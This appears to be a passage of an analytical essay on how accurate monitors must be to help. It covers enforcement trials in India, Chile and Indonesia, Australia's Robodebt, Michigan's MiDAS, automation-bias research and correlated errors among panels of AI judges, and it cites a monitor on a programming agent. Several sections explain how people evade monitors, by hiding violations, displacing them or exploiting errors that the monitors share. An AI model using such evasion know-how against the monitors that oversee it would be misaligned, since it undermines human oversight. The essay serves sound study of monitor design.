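The two trials took place in the same district, with the same charity and similar technology. The obvious difference is who controlled the workers' pay. Seva Mandir employed the teachers and calculated their pay from the photographs, while the nurses' pay depended on officials who could overrule the record. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary from the research centre that helped run the trial, concludes that supervisors with any discretion over incentives will quickly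 undermine them. Callen (2013) similarly concludes from the wider evidence that, apart from the teachers' cameras, more inspections have mostly failed to reduce absence among public workers, particularly where inspectors lack technology that limits their discretion.

This comparison is weakened by other differences between the two groups. The teachers were on short, flexible contracts and many people wanted their jobs, while most of the nurses had permanent posts and could resist together. The pay rules differed too. The nurses' trial alone provides better evidence. Its staff, machines and official penalties stayed much the same for over a year, but the effect went from large to nothing as the nurses and their supervisors changed how they used the exceptions.

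Excusing an absence weakens deterrence in the same way as an enforcer letting someone off as a favour. If officials excuse four in five absences, a machine that detects every absence deters no better than one that detects 20% of them with no excuses allowed.

The absences recorded in the register also didn't show the collapse. Only unannounced visits, by people who had no say over the nurses' pay, showed that the nurses weren't there. Seva Mandir did send the administration graphs of the rising number of exempt days, but the officials who received them also faced the nurses' complaints.

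Even the early success may have prevented little harm. The number of patients did not rise when the nurses were present, and a typical open centre had fewer than one patient at any given time. People may have already given up on the centres, or six months may have been too short for them to notice an improvement. The teachers' cameras did benefit pupils, so a monitor's benefit depends partly on how much people need the behaviour it enforces.

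### Illegal fish in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and popular fish, every September while it reproduces. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) report a trial of inspections during the 2015 ban. The trial covered 106 groups of street vendors, each of which moves between several markets on fixed days of the week. The government sent inspectors to 83 groups and none to the other 23. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

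The researchers also sent their own staff, dressed and trained to look like ordinary shoppers, to try to buy hake at the markets. These shoppers made about 900 visits and asked for hake even when none was on display, so the researchers could distinguish open sales from hidden ones.

Some vendors in the inspected markets hid their hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put it on ice and claimed it was caught in August, before the ban. The law also prohibited sales of frozen hake, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who made this claim. Many vendors told the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh. In the markets farthest from any inspections, nobody hid or froze hake after the inspections began.

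The trial also included an information campaign, which used letters, leaflets and posters to encourage consumers to respect the ban. The table shows each approach's effect on the share of stalls selling hake, in percentage points, compared with markets that got neither.

| | Fresh hake on display | Any hake, including hidden or frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | −17.8 | −13.0 |
| Information campaign | −13.3 | −13.1 |
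| Both | −17.9 | −13.9 |

Inspections appear to work better than information when only open sales are counted. When hidden and frozen fish are included, about a quarter of the inspections' effect disappears and the two approaches do equally well. An inspector's own count of illegal sales would have missed this drop, because the vendors were hiding the fish from inspectors in particular. None of the figures in the last column is precise enough to rule out zero effect by the usual standard, so Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak are not sure that inspections reduced the harm to the fish at all.

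Sales of hake in any form also fell in the comparison markets, by 36 percentage points, as September went on. Comparing only the inspected markets before and after the inspections would have greatly overstated the inspectors' effect, because most of the drop there would have happened without them.

### Why more inspections may not help

The trial inspected some vendors on a regular schedule, such as the same days every week, and others on days they couldn't predict. Predictable visits reduced sales of any hake by 6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Unpredictable visits reduced them by 19 points, and the difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.04).

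Some groups got one visit a week and others got more. Weekly visits seemed to work better, with a reduction of 16 points compared with 7, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore doesn't establish that extra visits did harm, though it suggests they brought no great benefit.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain both results with a model in which a vendor can sell openly, sell with precautions or not sell at all. In the model, each visit from an inspector makes the vendor expect more visits, which discourages selling, but it also teaches the vendor what inspectors overlook, which makes precautions work better.

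Suppose a vendor gains $20 from a day's hake sales and faces a 20% chance of an enforcement visit. If every visit leads to a $200 fine, the average fine is $40 a day, so the vendor stops selling. After several visits, the vendor learns that hiding the fish avoids the fine 70% of the time and costs $5 in lost sales. The average fine falls to 0.2 × 0.3 × $200 = $12, so selling is now worth $20 − $12 − $5 = $3, and the vendor starts again. Raising the chance of a visit to 30% would increase the average fine to $18 and make selling unprofitable. But more frequent visits also help vendors learn to avoid fines faster, and in the short run this can outweigh the added deterrence.

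The weekly data roughly fit this account. Frequent and infrequent visits had similar effects at first, but then the vendors visited more often began selling more. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it.

In the model, the disadvantage of frequent inspections is temporary. Once vendors have learned all the ways to evade inspectors, more visits mean fewer sales. A one-month ban may be too short to reach that point. If an enforcer has very few inspectors, sending them out unpredictably might spread them so thinly that no vendor has a reason to stop selling. In the long run, that enforcer would do better to concentrate on one market and accept violations in the other.

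### Audits of Indonesian roads

Inspectors in Chile could be fooled, but nobody suggested that they were generally open to bribes. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested a monitor with a worse reputation. A programme gave each of 608 Indonesian villages money, typically about $8,900, to surface a dirt road. Local officials could steal some of it by inflating receipts or billing for workers who had volunteered. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken had the agency tell a randomly chosen group of villages, before construction began, that it would audit every project in the group.

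According to J-PAL, people often considered the agency itself corrupt, so more audits might have led only to more bribes for auditors, with as much money missing as before.

Olken measured the missing money as the difference between what each village claimed to have spent on its road and an estimate of what the road actually cost. For the estimate, engineers dug samples from each finished road to work out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while other surveyors collected local prices and asked villagers about wages. Some material always washes or blows away, so Olken also built four short roads to measure how much disappears when nobody steals anything.

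Guaranteed audits cut the share of project spending that went missing from 27.7% to 19.2%, saving roughly $700 on a typical project. This is strong evidence for imperfect enforcement, especially as the comparison villages already faced a small risk of an audit. Most of the reduction came from deterrence, because the engineers finished measuring before the final round of audits, when auditors had visited only one village in each subdistrict, or about one in four.

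Still, nearly a fifth of the money was missing in villages whose officials knew that auditors would come. The audits mostly found procedural faults, such as paperwork errors, and rarely found proof of theft. An official who stole but kept tidy receipts was therefore much less likely to be caught than the 100% audit rate suggests.

The audits also led village officials to give more of the paid work to their own relatives. Auditors have trouble objecting to this, because the relatives may really have done the work. The audits still helped, since the audited roads contained more material, but the fall in missing money overstates the fall in corruption.

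Olken also tried a cheaper monitor, inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average amount missing hardly changed. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to check, but not missing materials. In some villages, the organisers also handed out anonymous comment forms. These helped only when schools distributed them, because village officials, like the nurses, could otherwise influence the monitoring, in their case by steering the forms to their supporters.

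### Who applies the penalty

One plausible reason the audits worked when the nurses' time stamps stopped working is that the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting in the village. Prosecutions were rare, but an official could still face angry neighbours and have to return the money. Those penalties didn't depend on a superior who preferred not to enforce them. J-PAL notes that audits had the most effect where officials faced elections soon, which fits this explanation.

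Fishing rules in South Africa show how corruption among inspectors and in the courts can weaken enforcement. For *Covenants with broken swords*, Sundström (2014) interviewed 34 inspectors, along with former managers and outside experts. Some inspectors accepted money, food or friendship from fishermen and in return enforced the rules poorly, shared information or even joined in the violations. Honest inspectors complained that their fines disappeared in the courts, where clerks and judges took bribes, so they saw little point in writing them.

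The interviews can't show whether these inspectors were better than none, because the study had no comparison without them. They do suggest that corrupt officials can undermine honest enforcers. If an official later cancels the fine, an honest enforcer deters no more than one who does favours, and may eventually stop trying.

### Where the violations go

In most of these cases, enforcement changed the form of violations as well as their number. Hake vendors also sold more in markets and on weekdays that inspectors hadn't visited, although this evidence is weaker because the inspectors chose which of a group's markets to visit. Drivers similarly brake for a speed camera and accelerate after passing it. Cameras that measure average speed over a long stretch of road make this less effective.

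Displacement can cancel the benefit of enforcement completely. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a study of Ecuador, where the tax authority got better information about firms' revenues. The firms reported higher revenues but raised their reported costs by about as much, so their total tax stayed the same. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also cite research in which intensive policing pushed crime into nearby areas and left overall violent crime unchanged.

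The difference seems to depend on how good the violator's unmonitored alternative is. A firm can report higher costs as easily as lower revenue, so it loses nothing by switching. A vendor who hides hake loses passing customers, and hiring a cousin is probably worth less to an official than pocketing the cash. When the alternative is worse for the violator, some people won't bother with it. A developer choosing what a monitor should cover can therefore ask what a violator would do next, and how much they would lose by doing it.

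Displacement isn't inevitable either. In the early months of the nurses' trial, nurses at monitored centres were also more likely to come to work on unmonitored days. The Chilean researchers found no sign of extra hake sales in uninspected markets that were near inspected ones or shared their suppliers. Their estimates were imprecise but, if anything, suggested that sales there fell.

Inspected markets also had fewer fish stalls in the second half of September. The fall in illegal sales was therefore larger than the table shows, because closed stalls sold no hake. The closures also meant fewer sales of legal fish, which is a drawback.

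### When a fine becomes a price

Weak enforcement could also do harm by changing what people think of the rule. The best-known evidence is *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and they continued to do so after the centres abolished the fine.

The usual explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to the staff who had to wait, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy cheaply.

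Adding guilt to the deterrence formula shows when this would matter. Suppose guilt about being late feels as bad to a parent as losing $10, and the average fine, allowing for undetected lateness, is $4. With no fine, the parent comes late only if the extra time is worth more than $10. If the fine adds to the guilt, that threshold rises to $14. If the fine replaces the guilt, the threshold falls to $4, and parents who value the time at between $4 and $10 start coming late. Enforcement backfires when it removes more guilt than it adds in expected penalties. An unreliable monitor is more likely to backfire than a reliable one because the expected penalty, (*d* − *f*)*s*, is smaller.

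Guilt may be only part of the explanation. Before the fine, parents could not be sure what would happen if they were often late, and the centre might have asked them to leave. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would follow, and parents remembered this after it was abolished. On this reading, the harm comes from announcing a weak penalty rather than from using money.

The field trials give only limited support to the fear that fines discourage good behavior. Duflo and colleagues listed the loss of teachers' own motivation among the reasons their scheme might fail. The scheme cost teachers 50 rupees for most days they missed, yet absence halved and teachers who came to work taught as much as before. But 50 rupees was a full day's pay, and teachers who were already missing more than 40% of their days may not have had much sense of obligation to lose.

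The nurses are a better test, because their penalties became weak. The official rule also implied that absence was acceptable, since nurses could miss up to half of the monitored days without penalty. If this had led them to see attendance as a matter of pay rather than duty, their attendance should have fallen below that of unmonitored nurses. On Mondays in July 2007 it did, at about 25% compared with 35% for unmonitored nurses. Over the whole period from November to June, though, the two groups had equal attendance, so the July gap may be due to chance. The failed scheme wasted Seva Mandir's money, but the evidence that it lowered attendance is weak.

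Enforcement can also strengthen a norm by making people aware of it. In Chile, shoppers in inspected markets were about 8 percentage points more likely to mention the hake ban without being asked, even without an information campaign. In markets with a campaign but no inspections, the increase was 15 points. The campaign involved no threat of punishment, and vendors in those markets did not start hiding or freezing their hake.

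These results make it less surprising that Alam and Rai's paid punishers did harm in the laboratory while flawed enforcement mostly helped in the field. In their game, more than half of the players shared even when there was no punisher, so there was a good deal of voluntary fairness to lose. The Indonesian officials were already taking about a quarter of the road money. A weak monitor is riskier where most people follow the rule without enforcement than where violations are common.

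## How accurate must a monitor be to do more good than harm?

A company deciding whether to install a monitor needs to estimate its benefits and harms before it has any results. It can do this with a short formula if it knows roughly how common violations are and how much harm each kind of error causes.

### A formula for net benefit

Let π be the base rate, since *b* now stands for the gain from a violation. Each violation does harm *H*, and acting on a flag prevents a share *e* of that harm. Stopping a permitted action causes a loss of *C*, and running the monitor costs *k* per action. For now, assume that people attempt the same number of violations with or without the monitor.

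An action is a violation with probability π, the monitor flags it with probability *d*, and acting on the flag saves *eH*. An action is permitted with probability 1 − π, the monitor wrongly flags it with probability *f*, and stopping it costs *C*. The net benefit per action is therefore

π*deH* − (1 − π)*fC* − *k*

The monitor is better than no monitoring when this is above zero. If the running cost is too small to matter, the condition becomes

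*d*/*f* > ((1 − π)/π) × (*C*/*eH*)

The left side is how many times likelier the monitor is to flag a violation than a permitted action. The right side is the number of permitted actions for every violation, multiplied by the cost of a wrongful stop relative to the harm that a correct one averts. A monitor that is accurate enough for one job can therefore be far too inaccurate for another. (With a running cost, the least ratio is ((1 − π)*C* + *k*/*f*)/(π*eH*).)

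In the earlier example, the agent proposes 10,000 payments, 10 of them fraudulent, and the monitor has *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05. Suppose a wrongly stopped payment costs $10 in staff time and apologies, and stopping a fraudulent payment saves its full amount.

| | Each fraud costs $10,000 | Each fraud costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by stopping 8 frauds | $80,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of about 500 false alarms | $4,995 | $4,995 |
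| Net benefit before running costs | $75,005 | −$995 |
| Least *d*/*f* that beats no monitoring | about 1 | about 20 |

The monitor's ratio is 0.8/0.05 = 16, which is more than enough when a fraud costs $10,000 but too low when it costs $500. The break-even point is about $624 per fraud. If the company discovered frauds only after paying and could recover half the money, *e* would be 0.5 and the break-even point would double.

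For the $10,000 frauds, the company doesn't need a precise estimate of the base rate. If fraud were ten times rarer than the company thought, the minimum ratio would rise to about 10, and the monitor would still pay for itself.

For the $500 frauds, better detection hardly helps. A monitor that caught all ten would save $5,000 and still cost $4,995 in false alarms. A stricter monitor, with *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.01, does much better. It stops only 6 frauds but raises about 100 false alarms, for a net benefit of about $2,000. The loose setting catches 2 more frauds than the strict one and raises 400 more false alarms, which is worthwhile at $10,000 a fraud but not at $500.

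The company could also keep the loose setting and have a clerk review each flagged payment before stopping it. If each review costs $2 and the clerk always judges correctly, reviewing all 508 flags costs about $1,015 and saves $4,000. The monitor's accuracy is the same, but a false alarm now costs $2 instead of $10.

Anthropic's check on its programming agent catches 83% of violations and wrongly flags 0.4% of ordinary commands, a ratio of about 200. If one command in a thousand were a violation, the check would be worth running if a violation did at least about five times as much harm as wrongly blocking an ordinary command. For the payments monitor, the corresponding factor is 62.

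### Adding deterrence

If the monitor also discourages violations, the base rate falls from π₀ without the monitor to π₁ with it. The company saves the full harm of each deterred violation, so the net benefit per action becomes

(π₀ − π₁)*H* + π₁*deH* − (1 − π₁)*fC* − *k*

The frauds in the table are again $500 each. People attempt 10 frauds per 10,000 payments with the monitor in place, and they would attempt more without it.

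| Frauds deterred | Net benefit | Least *d*/*f* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$995 | 20 |
| 2 | $5 | 16 |
| 5 | $1,505 | 10 |
| 10 | $4,005 | 0 |

The monitor is worth having if it deters two frauds. If it deters ten, the savings cover the cost of the false alarms even if it never catches anyone, though it won't deter people for long in that case. Displaced frauds don't count as deterred here.

Strong deterrence makes a monitor look worse in its own records. Suppose people would attempt 30 frauds without the monitor but attempt only one with it. On average, its records show $400 saved by interception and $5,000 lost to false alarms, although it saves the company about $9,900 overall.

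### Why free information should do no harm

A standard result in decision theory seems to make this arithmetic unnecessary. Free information can't leave a person worse off on average, as long as the person knows how reliable it is and can ignore it. The person can still do whatever they would have done without the information, and will switch only if it makes another choice better.

With the $500 frauds, a flagged payment has a 1.6% chance of being fraudulent. Stopping it saves $7.88 on average and costs $9.84, so a company that knows these figures will ignore the flag. It then breaks even instead of losing $995. With the $10,000 frauds, stopping a flagged payment saves about $158 on average, so the company stops every flagged payment. An unreliable monitor would therefore never be worse than none, apart from its running cost.

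Companies are often not free to ignore a flag. The software may block flagged payments automatically, or an insurer or regulator may require the company to block them. A manager may also feel unable to overrule the monitor, because people will remember the one flagged payment that turned out to be fraud more than the sixty legitimate payments refused along with it.

Reading flags also takes time that could usually go to other work. At five minutes each, the 508 flags take a clerk about 42 hours. If the clerk would otherwise have uncovered a larger payroll fraud in that time, the monitor has made the company poorer, even if the clerk handles every flag correctly.

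The proof also assumes that everyone else's behaviour is fixed. Honest suppliers may leave when a monitor keeps accusing them, and dishonest ones may learn what it overlooks, as the Chilean fish vendors did. The freedom to ignore flags, which the proof relies on, can also be harmful. If acting on flags for $500 frauds loses money, a company will sensibly ignore them all, and thieves who realise this will not be deterred. The company would be better off committing to act on every flag if doing so would deter more than two frauds.

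Finally, people may stop checking for themselves. Suppose a clerk who reads every invoice catches half of all frauds. The company then installs a monitor that catches 40%, and the clerk starts to rely on it. To keep overall detection at 50%, the clerk has to catch at least one in six of the frauds that the monitor misses. If the clerk stops reading unflagged invoices, detection falls to 40%. Because the company already had a human check, the monitor has to improve on that check to do any good.

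In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested what people do when an automated aid first fails after working correctly many times. If the aid gives wrong advice, such as a false alarm from a monitor, people may follow it, which is called automation bias. If it gives no advice when it should, as when a monitor misses a problem, people may fail to notice the problem themselves, which is called complacency.

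### How people use unreliable alarms

The best-known estimate, from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, is that an automated aid becomes worse than none below about 70% reliability. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task, such as flying an aircraft or watching for rare events, with and without an automated aid. Each comparison got a positive score if people did significantly better with the aid, a negative score if significantly worse, and zero otherwise. A line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a margin of error from 63% to 77%.

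The people in these studies could see all the raw information and knew that the aid made mistakes. They could have ignored it, so in theory even a very poor aid should have done them no harm.

In *Separation Management*, a 2012 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter methods. They dropped seven of the studies, mostly because these lacked a proper comparison with unaided work, and added three others. They also measured how much the aid changed performance, instead of only whether the change was statistically significant. They estimated the threshold at 65%, close to the original figure, but with a margin of error from 39% to 72%.

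The evidence may not support even that range. Only two of the twelve studies found that people did worse with an aid, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a threshold. Reliability also explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped.

In both studies, people were doing several tasks at once, and the harm occurred in tasks other than their main one. This fits the idea that an alarm does harm by drawing attention away from other tasks. None of the studies in which people had only one task found that the aid made them perform worse.

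### What 70% reliability means

Reliability in this research is the share of all judgements that are correct, including decisions not to flag harmless cases. The payments monitor judges 8 frauds and about 9,490 permitted payments correctly, so it is 95% reliable, even though more than 98% of its flags are wrong. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% reliable, so passing the 70% mark is almost no evidence that a monitor for rare violations is useful.

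Reliability treats a miss and a false alarm as equally serious. Even if they are (*eH* = *C*) and the monitor costs nothing to run, the reliability it needs depends on how common violations are. Under the net-benefit formula, a monitor is better than none when its reliability exceeds 1 − π, which is the score for never flagging anything. That threshold is 50% if half of all cases are violations and 99.9% if one in a thousand is.

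Rein and colleagues list the error rates of the aids in each study, and some of them show how little we can learn from reliability alone. The table gives effects as the change in people's performance in standard deviations, where 0.8 or more counts as large. The ranges cover different measures or display formats within a study.

| Task | Reliability | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts correct | Effect of the aid |
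|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial detection task | 95% | 40% | 3% | 40% | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Artificial visual search | 75% | 75% | 25% | 23% | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Driving | 71% | 100% | 47% | 56% | 1.1 |
| Flying, with many false alarms | 60% | 100% | 80% | 56% | −2.4 to −2.2 |
| Flying, with many misses | 60% | 20% | 0% | 100% | −1.0 to 0.4 |

In the detection task, students did better with an aid that missed 60% of the events and was wrong in 60% of its alerts. The two flying aids were equally reliable, but the one that kept raising false alarms did much more harm than the one that missed events. Across all the studies, the link between false alarms and poor performance was weak, and it reversed when Rein and colleagues removed four extreme results, so false alarms may not be worse than misses in general.

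They tried to apply the threshold to a program that predicts when two aircraft will come too close, but whether the program was accurate enough for controllers' main radar display depended on how many harmless pairs of aircraft they counted. Its reliability was above the 39% to 72% range when they gave it credit for every harmless pair in the data that it had correctly ignored, and below the range when they gave it no credit for those pairs. Similarly, a company could raise its monitor's measured reliability by running it on a million payments that nobody would suspect.

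A later experiment gives some support for a threshold. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether a signal was present, with or without an aid. Aids that were 85% and 96% reliable improved their judgement, but one that was 60% reliable did not. The two also cite recent studies in which people fell well short of making the best use of an aid. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may keep relying on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable even when they would do better to ignore it.

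The evidence supports a rough rule that people gain little from an aid that is wrong a third of the time, at least when they have other work to do and the events it is meant to detect are common. The evidence doesn't establish a minimum accuracy for automated monitors in general.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to find people who had received too much in social security payments. These payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The system divided the recorded income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt if the average was higher than what the person had reported.

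Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then leaves the job and claims a student payment for the next six months. She correctly reports no income while on the payment. The system averages her earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, so it flags her for failing to report A$1,000 a fortnight. Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to admit that the debts were unlawful, had been in much the same position.

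Cases like hers were normal. According to an Austaxpolicy article by a researcher who analysed the government's data for the later royal commission, few recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. The share was below 3% for youth payments, about 5% for unemployment benefits and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. The average was a poor guide to fortnightly income for the rest, more than 80% of whom had periods when they earned at least A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average.

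Government staff had used averaging before Robodebt, but they also examined the person's file and asked employers for information before deciding that a debt existed. According to a passage from the royal commission's report, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, Robodebt shifted this work to recipients. They had to disprove the figure, sometimes years later, or the system would raise a debt automatically and could add a 10% penalty.

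According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Many could not afford to pay. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from one of the scheme's letters.

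The actual false-alarm rate is still unknown. The debts had no legal basis because averaging couldn't prove them, but some people may have been overpaid. Early press reports, such as *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017), put the error rate at 20%, or about 4,000 of the 20,000 notices sent each week. Gizmodo Australia reported that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, found this rate consistent with the old manual process. Automation had greatly increased the number of cases, so the same error rate did far more harm.

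*Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (Manthorpe, 2019), a follow-up report by the Ombudsman, examined how often the department reduced or cancelled a debt after the person got in touch. The share fell from about 16% before April 2017 to about 8% afterwards, which was similar to the share in the department's other debt programmes. It counted only errors that people had challenged, so the fall may not mean that fewer debts were wrong. When the department wrote to 114,653 people to tell them they could ask for a review, 4,857 replied and 707 asked for one. A monitor's operator can't learn its false-alarm rate from complaints if most of the people it flags never complain.

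In the formula, Robodebt's main failure was in (1 − π)*fC*, the harm from false alarms. Its method raised *f* for anyone with irregular work, and its designers treated *C* as negligible, as though an innocent person could easily clear up a mistake. Because the debts followed automatically, staff could no longer ignore a bad flag.

The scheme failed even to save the government money. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives the planned savings as A$4.7 billion. The royal commission put the actual savings at A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million, according to figures read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Those costs include suspending and reversing the scheme, so they combine the running cost *k* with part of the cost of false alarms. They exclude the harm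 to the people accused. In 2026, a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion.

Several recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make the terms of the formula easier to estimate or control. The commission wanted departments to document the assumptions behind their expected savings, which would let others test the claimed benefit. It also called for outside experts to have access to the algorithms and for a clear way to challenge automated decisions, which reduces the harm from a false alarm. The auditing body it proposed could measure error rates without waiting for complaints.

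### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). An Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2017) specifies that this figure applies to cases the computer had decided. If the rest were as bad as those reviewed, MiDAS wrongly accused about 50,000 people. Bridge Michigan puts the number at 40,000.

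The 93% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the false-alarm rate, which also depends on how many honest claims MiDAS left alone. It is also slightly lower than the payments monitor's 98%. MiDAS was much more harmful because each false alarm cost far more. A wrongly stopped payment in the example costs $10, while FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people in Michigan faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The state's auditors also found that the agency needed to explain more clearly to people why it was accusing them of fraud. Without a clear explanation, a wrong finding was harder to contest.

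MiDAS made 93 wrong findings for every 7 correct ones, so it could do more good than harm only if each correct finding averted more than 13 times as much harm as each wrong one caused. That was very unlikely, because a correct finding could recover benefits that the state should not have paid, while a wrong one took similar benefits from somebody entitled to them and added a penalty. The term (1 − π)*fC* was again too large, this time mostly because *C* was so high.

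MiDAS couldn't take bribes, but the agency that ran it had a financial interest in the penalties and little financial reason to notice wrongful ones. Penalties and interest went into a state fund, which grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Each wrongful penalty moved money from the person accused to the state, so *C* was negative in the state's own accounts and a higher false-alarm rate looked like better performance.

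From August 2015, trained staff investigated each suspected case of fraud and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information, so a flag no longer led straight to a penalty. The state had repaid $5.4 million by December 2016, and it settled a class action for $20 million in 2022.

The agency later had the opposite problem when it removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic, according to an audit reported by Bridge Michigan. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that auditors found more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022. It isn't clear how much of that money the missing controls would have saved, since the agency was also handling claims in exceptional circumstances. But some of the payments went to people in prison, and comparing claims with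 prison records should raise few false alarms. An agency that responds to a bad monitor by removing all its controls can lose accurate checks like this one.

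## Do several unreliable monitors add up to a reliable one?

A company whose monitor isn't accurate enough can add more monitors instead of replacing it. How much this helps depends on how the company combines their verdicts and how often the monitors make the same mistake.

### Combining three monitors

Suppose a company has three payment monitors that each have *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05 and make unrelated mistakes. If it blocks a payment whenever any monitor flags it, a fraud gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But a correct payment gets through only if none flags it, so the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. If the company instead blocks only payments that at least two monitors flag, it misses 10.4% of frauds and wrongly blocks 0.7% of correct payments.

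Majority voting therefore makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single monitor. Blocking on any flag catches more frauds than majority voting but stops about twenty times as many correct payments. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and each wrongly blocked payment costs $10, blocking on any flag is better than majority voting only when a fraud costs more than about $14,000. Majority voting also deters slightly more fraud. Under the (*d* − *f*)*s* condition, a $100 sanction deters frauds that gain up to $89 with majority voting, $85 with blocking on any flag and $75 with one monitor.

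These figures are for monitors that err independently. Suppose instead that in 30% of cases all three share a single verdict, perhaps because they rely on the same document, and that in the other 70% they err independently.

| Rule | Misses, unrelated mistakes | False alarms, unrelated mistakes | Misses, 30% copies | False alarms, 30% copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
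| Any of three flags | 0.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 11.5% |
| Two of three flag | 10.4% | 0.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| All three flag | 48.8% | 0.01% | 40.2% | 1.5% |

Under the any-flag rule, misses rise eightfold. When the verdicts are copies, the three monitors act as one that misses 20% of frauds, and this alone lets through 0.3 × 20% = 6% of all frauds. Adding more monitors of the same kind can't bring misses below 6%, and ten of them would wrongly block about 30% of correct payments. Two monitors that never copied each other would miss only 4% of frauds and wrongly block just under 10% of correct payments.

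The 30% figure is also an average over ordinary cases. A thief who knows what the monitors have in common can raise it to 100%, which makes three monitors no better than one.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

In the copying example, the correlation between any two monitors' mistakes is 0.3, on a scale where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical ones. Researchers have measured this correlation in panels of AI judges (models that grade or compare answers). They often convert it into effective votes, the number of votes with unrelated mistakes that would carry as much information. For *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ, the formula is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). Three monitors with ρ = 0.3 give 1.9 effective votes, and adding more monitors can never raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

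*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced less than one such question. The majority was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had been just as accurate individually and their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

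Some of this shortfall may come from the questions. Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree and treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct, so a judge could be marked wrong for siding with a reasonable minority. But how much people disagreed on each question explained only a small part of the shortfall. People's errors were also less alike than the models' errors, giving 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

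Other panels have given similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges together gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 combinations of models and instructions to check labels for online products, and the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

A panel may still be worth using despite these numbers. The *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than any of its members. Kohli's panel was more accurate than its average member, which was right 67.5% of the time, but it was barely better than the best member on one set of questions and worse on two others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A panel is therefore most useful to a company that doesn't know which model is best.

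The Colombian study also shows why a majority vote can fail even when some models are right. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the correct answer, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer and could outvote the ones that were right. A company that blocks whenever any monitor raises a flag would act on more correct flags than one that follows the majority, but it would also have more false alarms.

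Using models from different developers helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found no simple explanation for the shared errors in model family, instruction style or training seed (the random starting point of training). In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

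### Counting sources instead of votes

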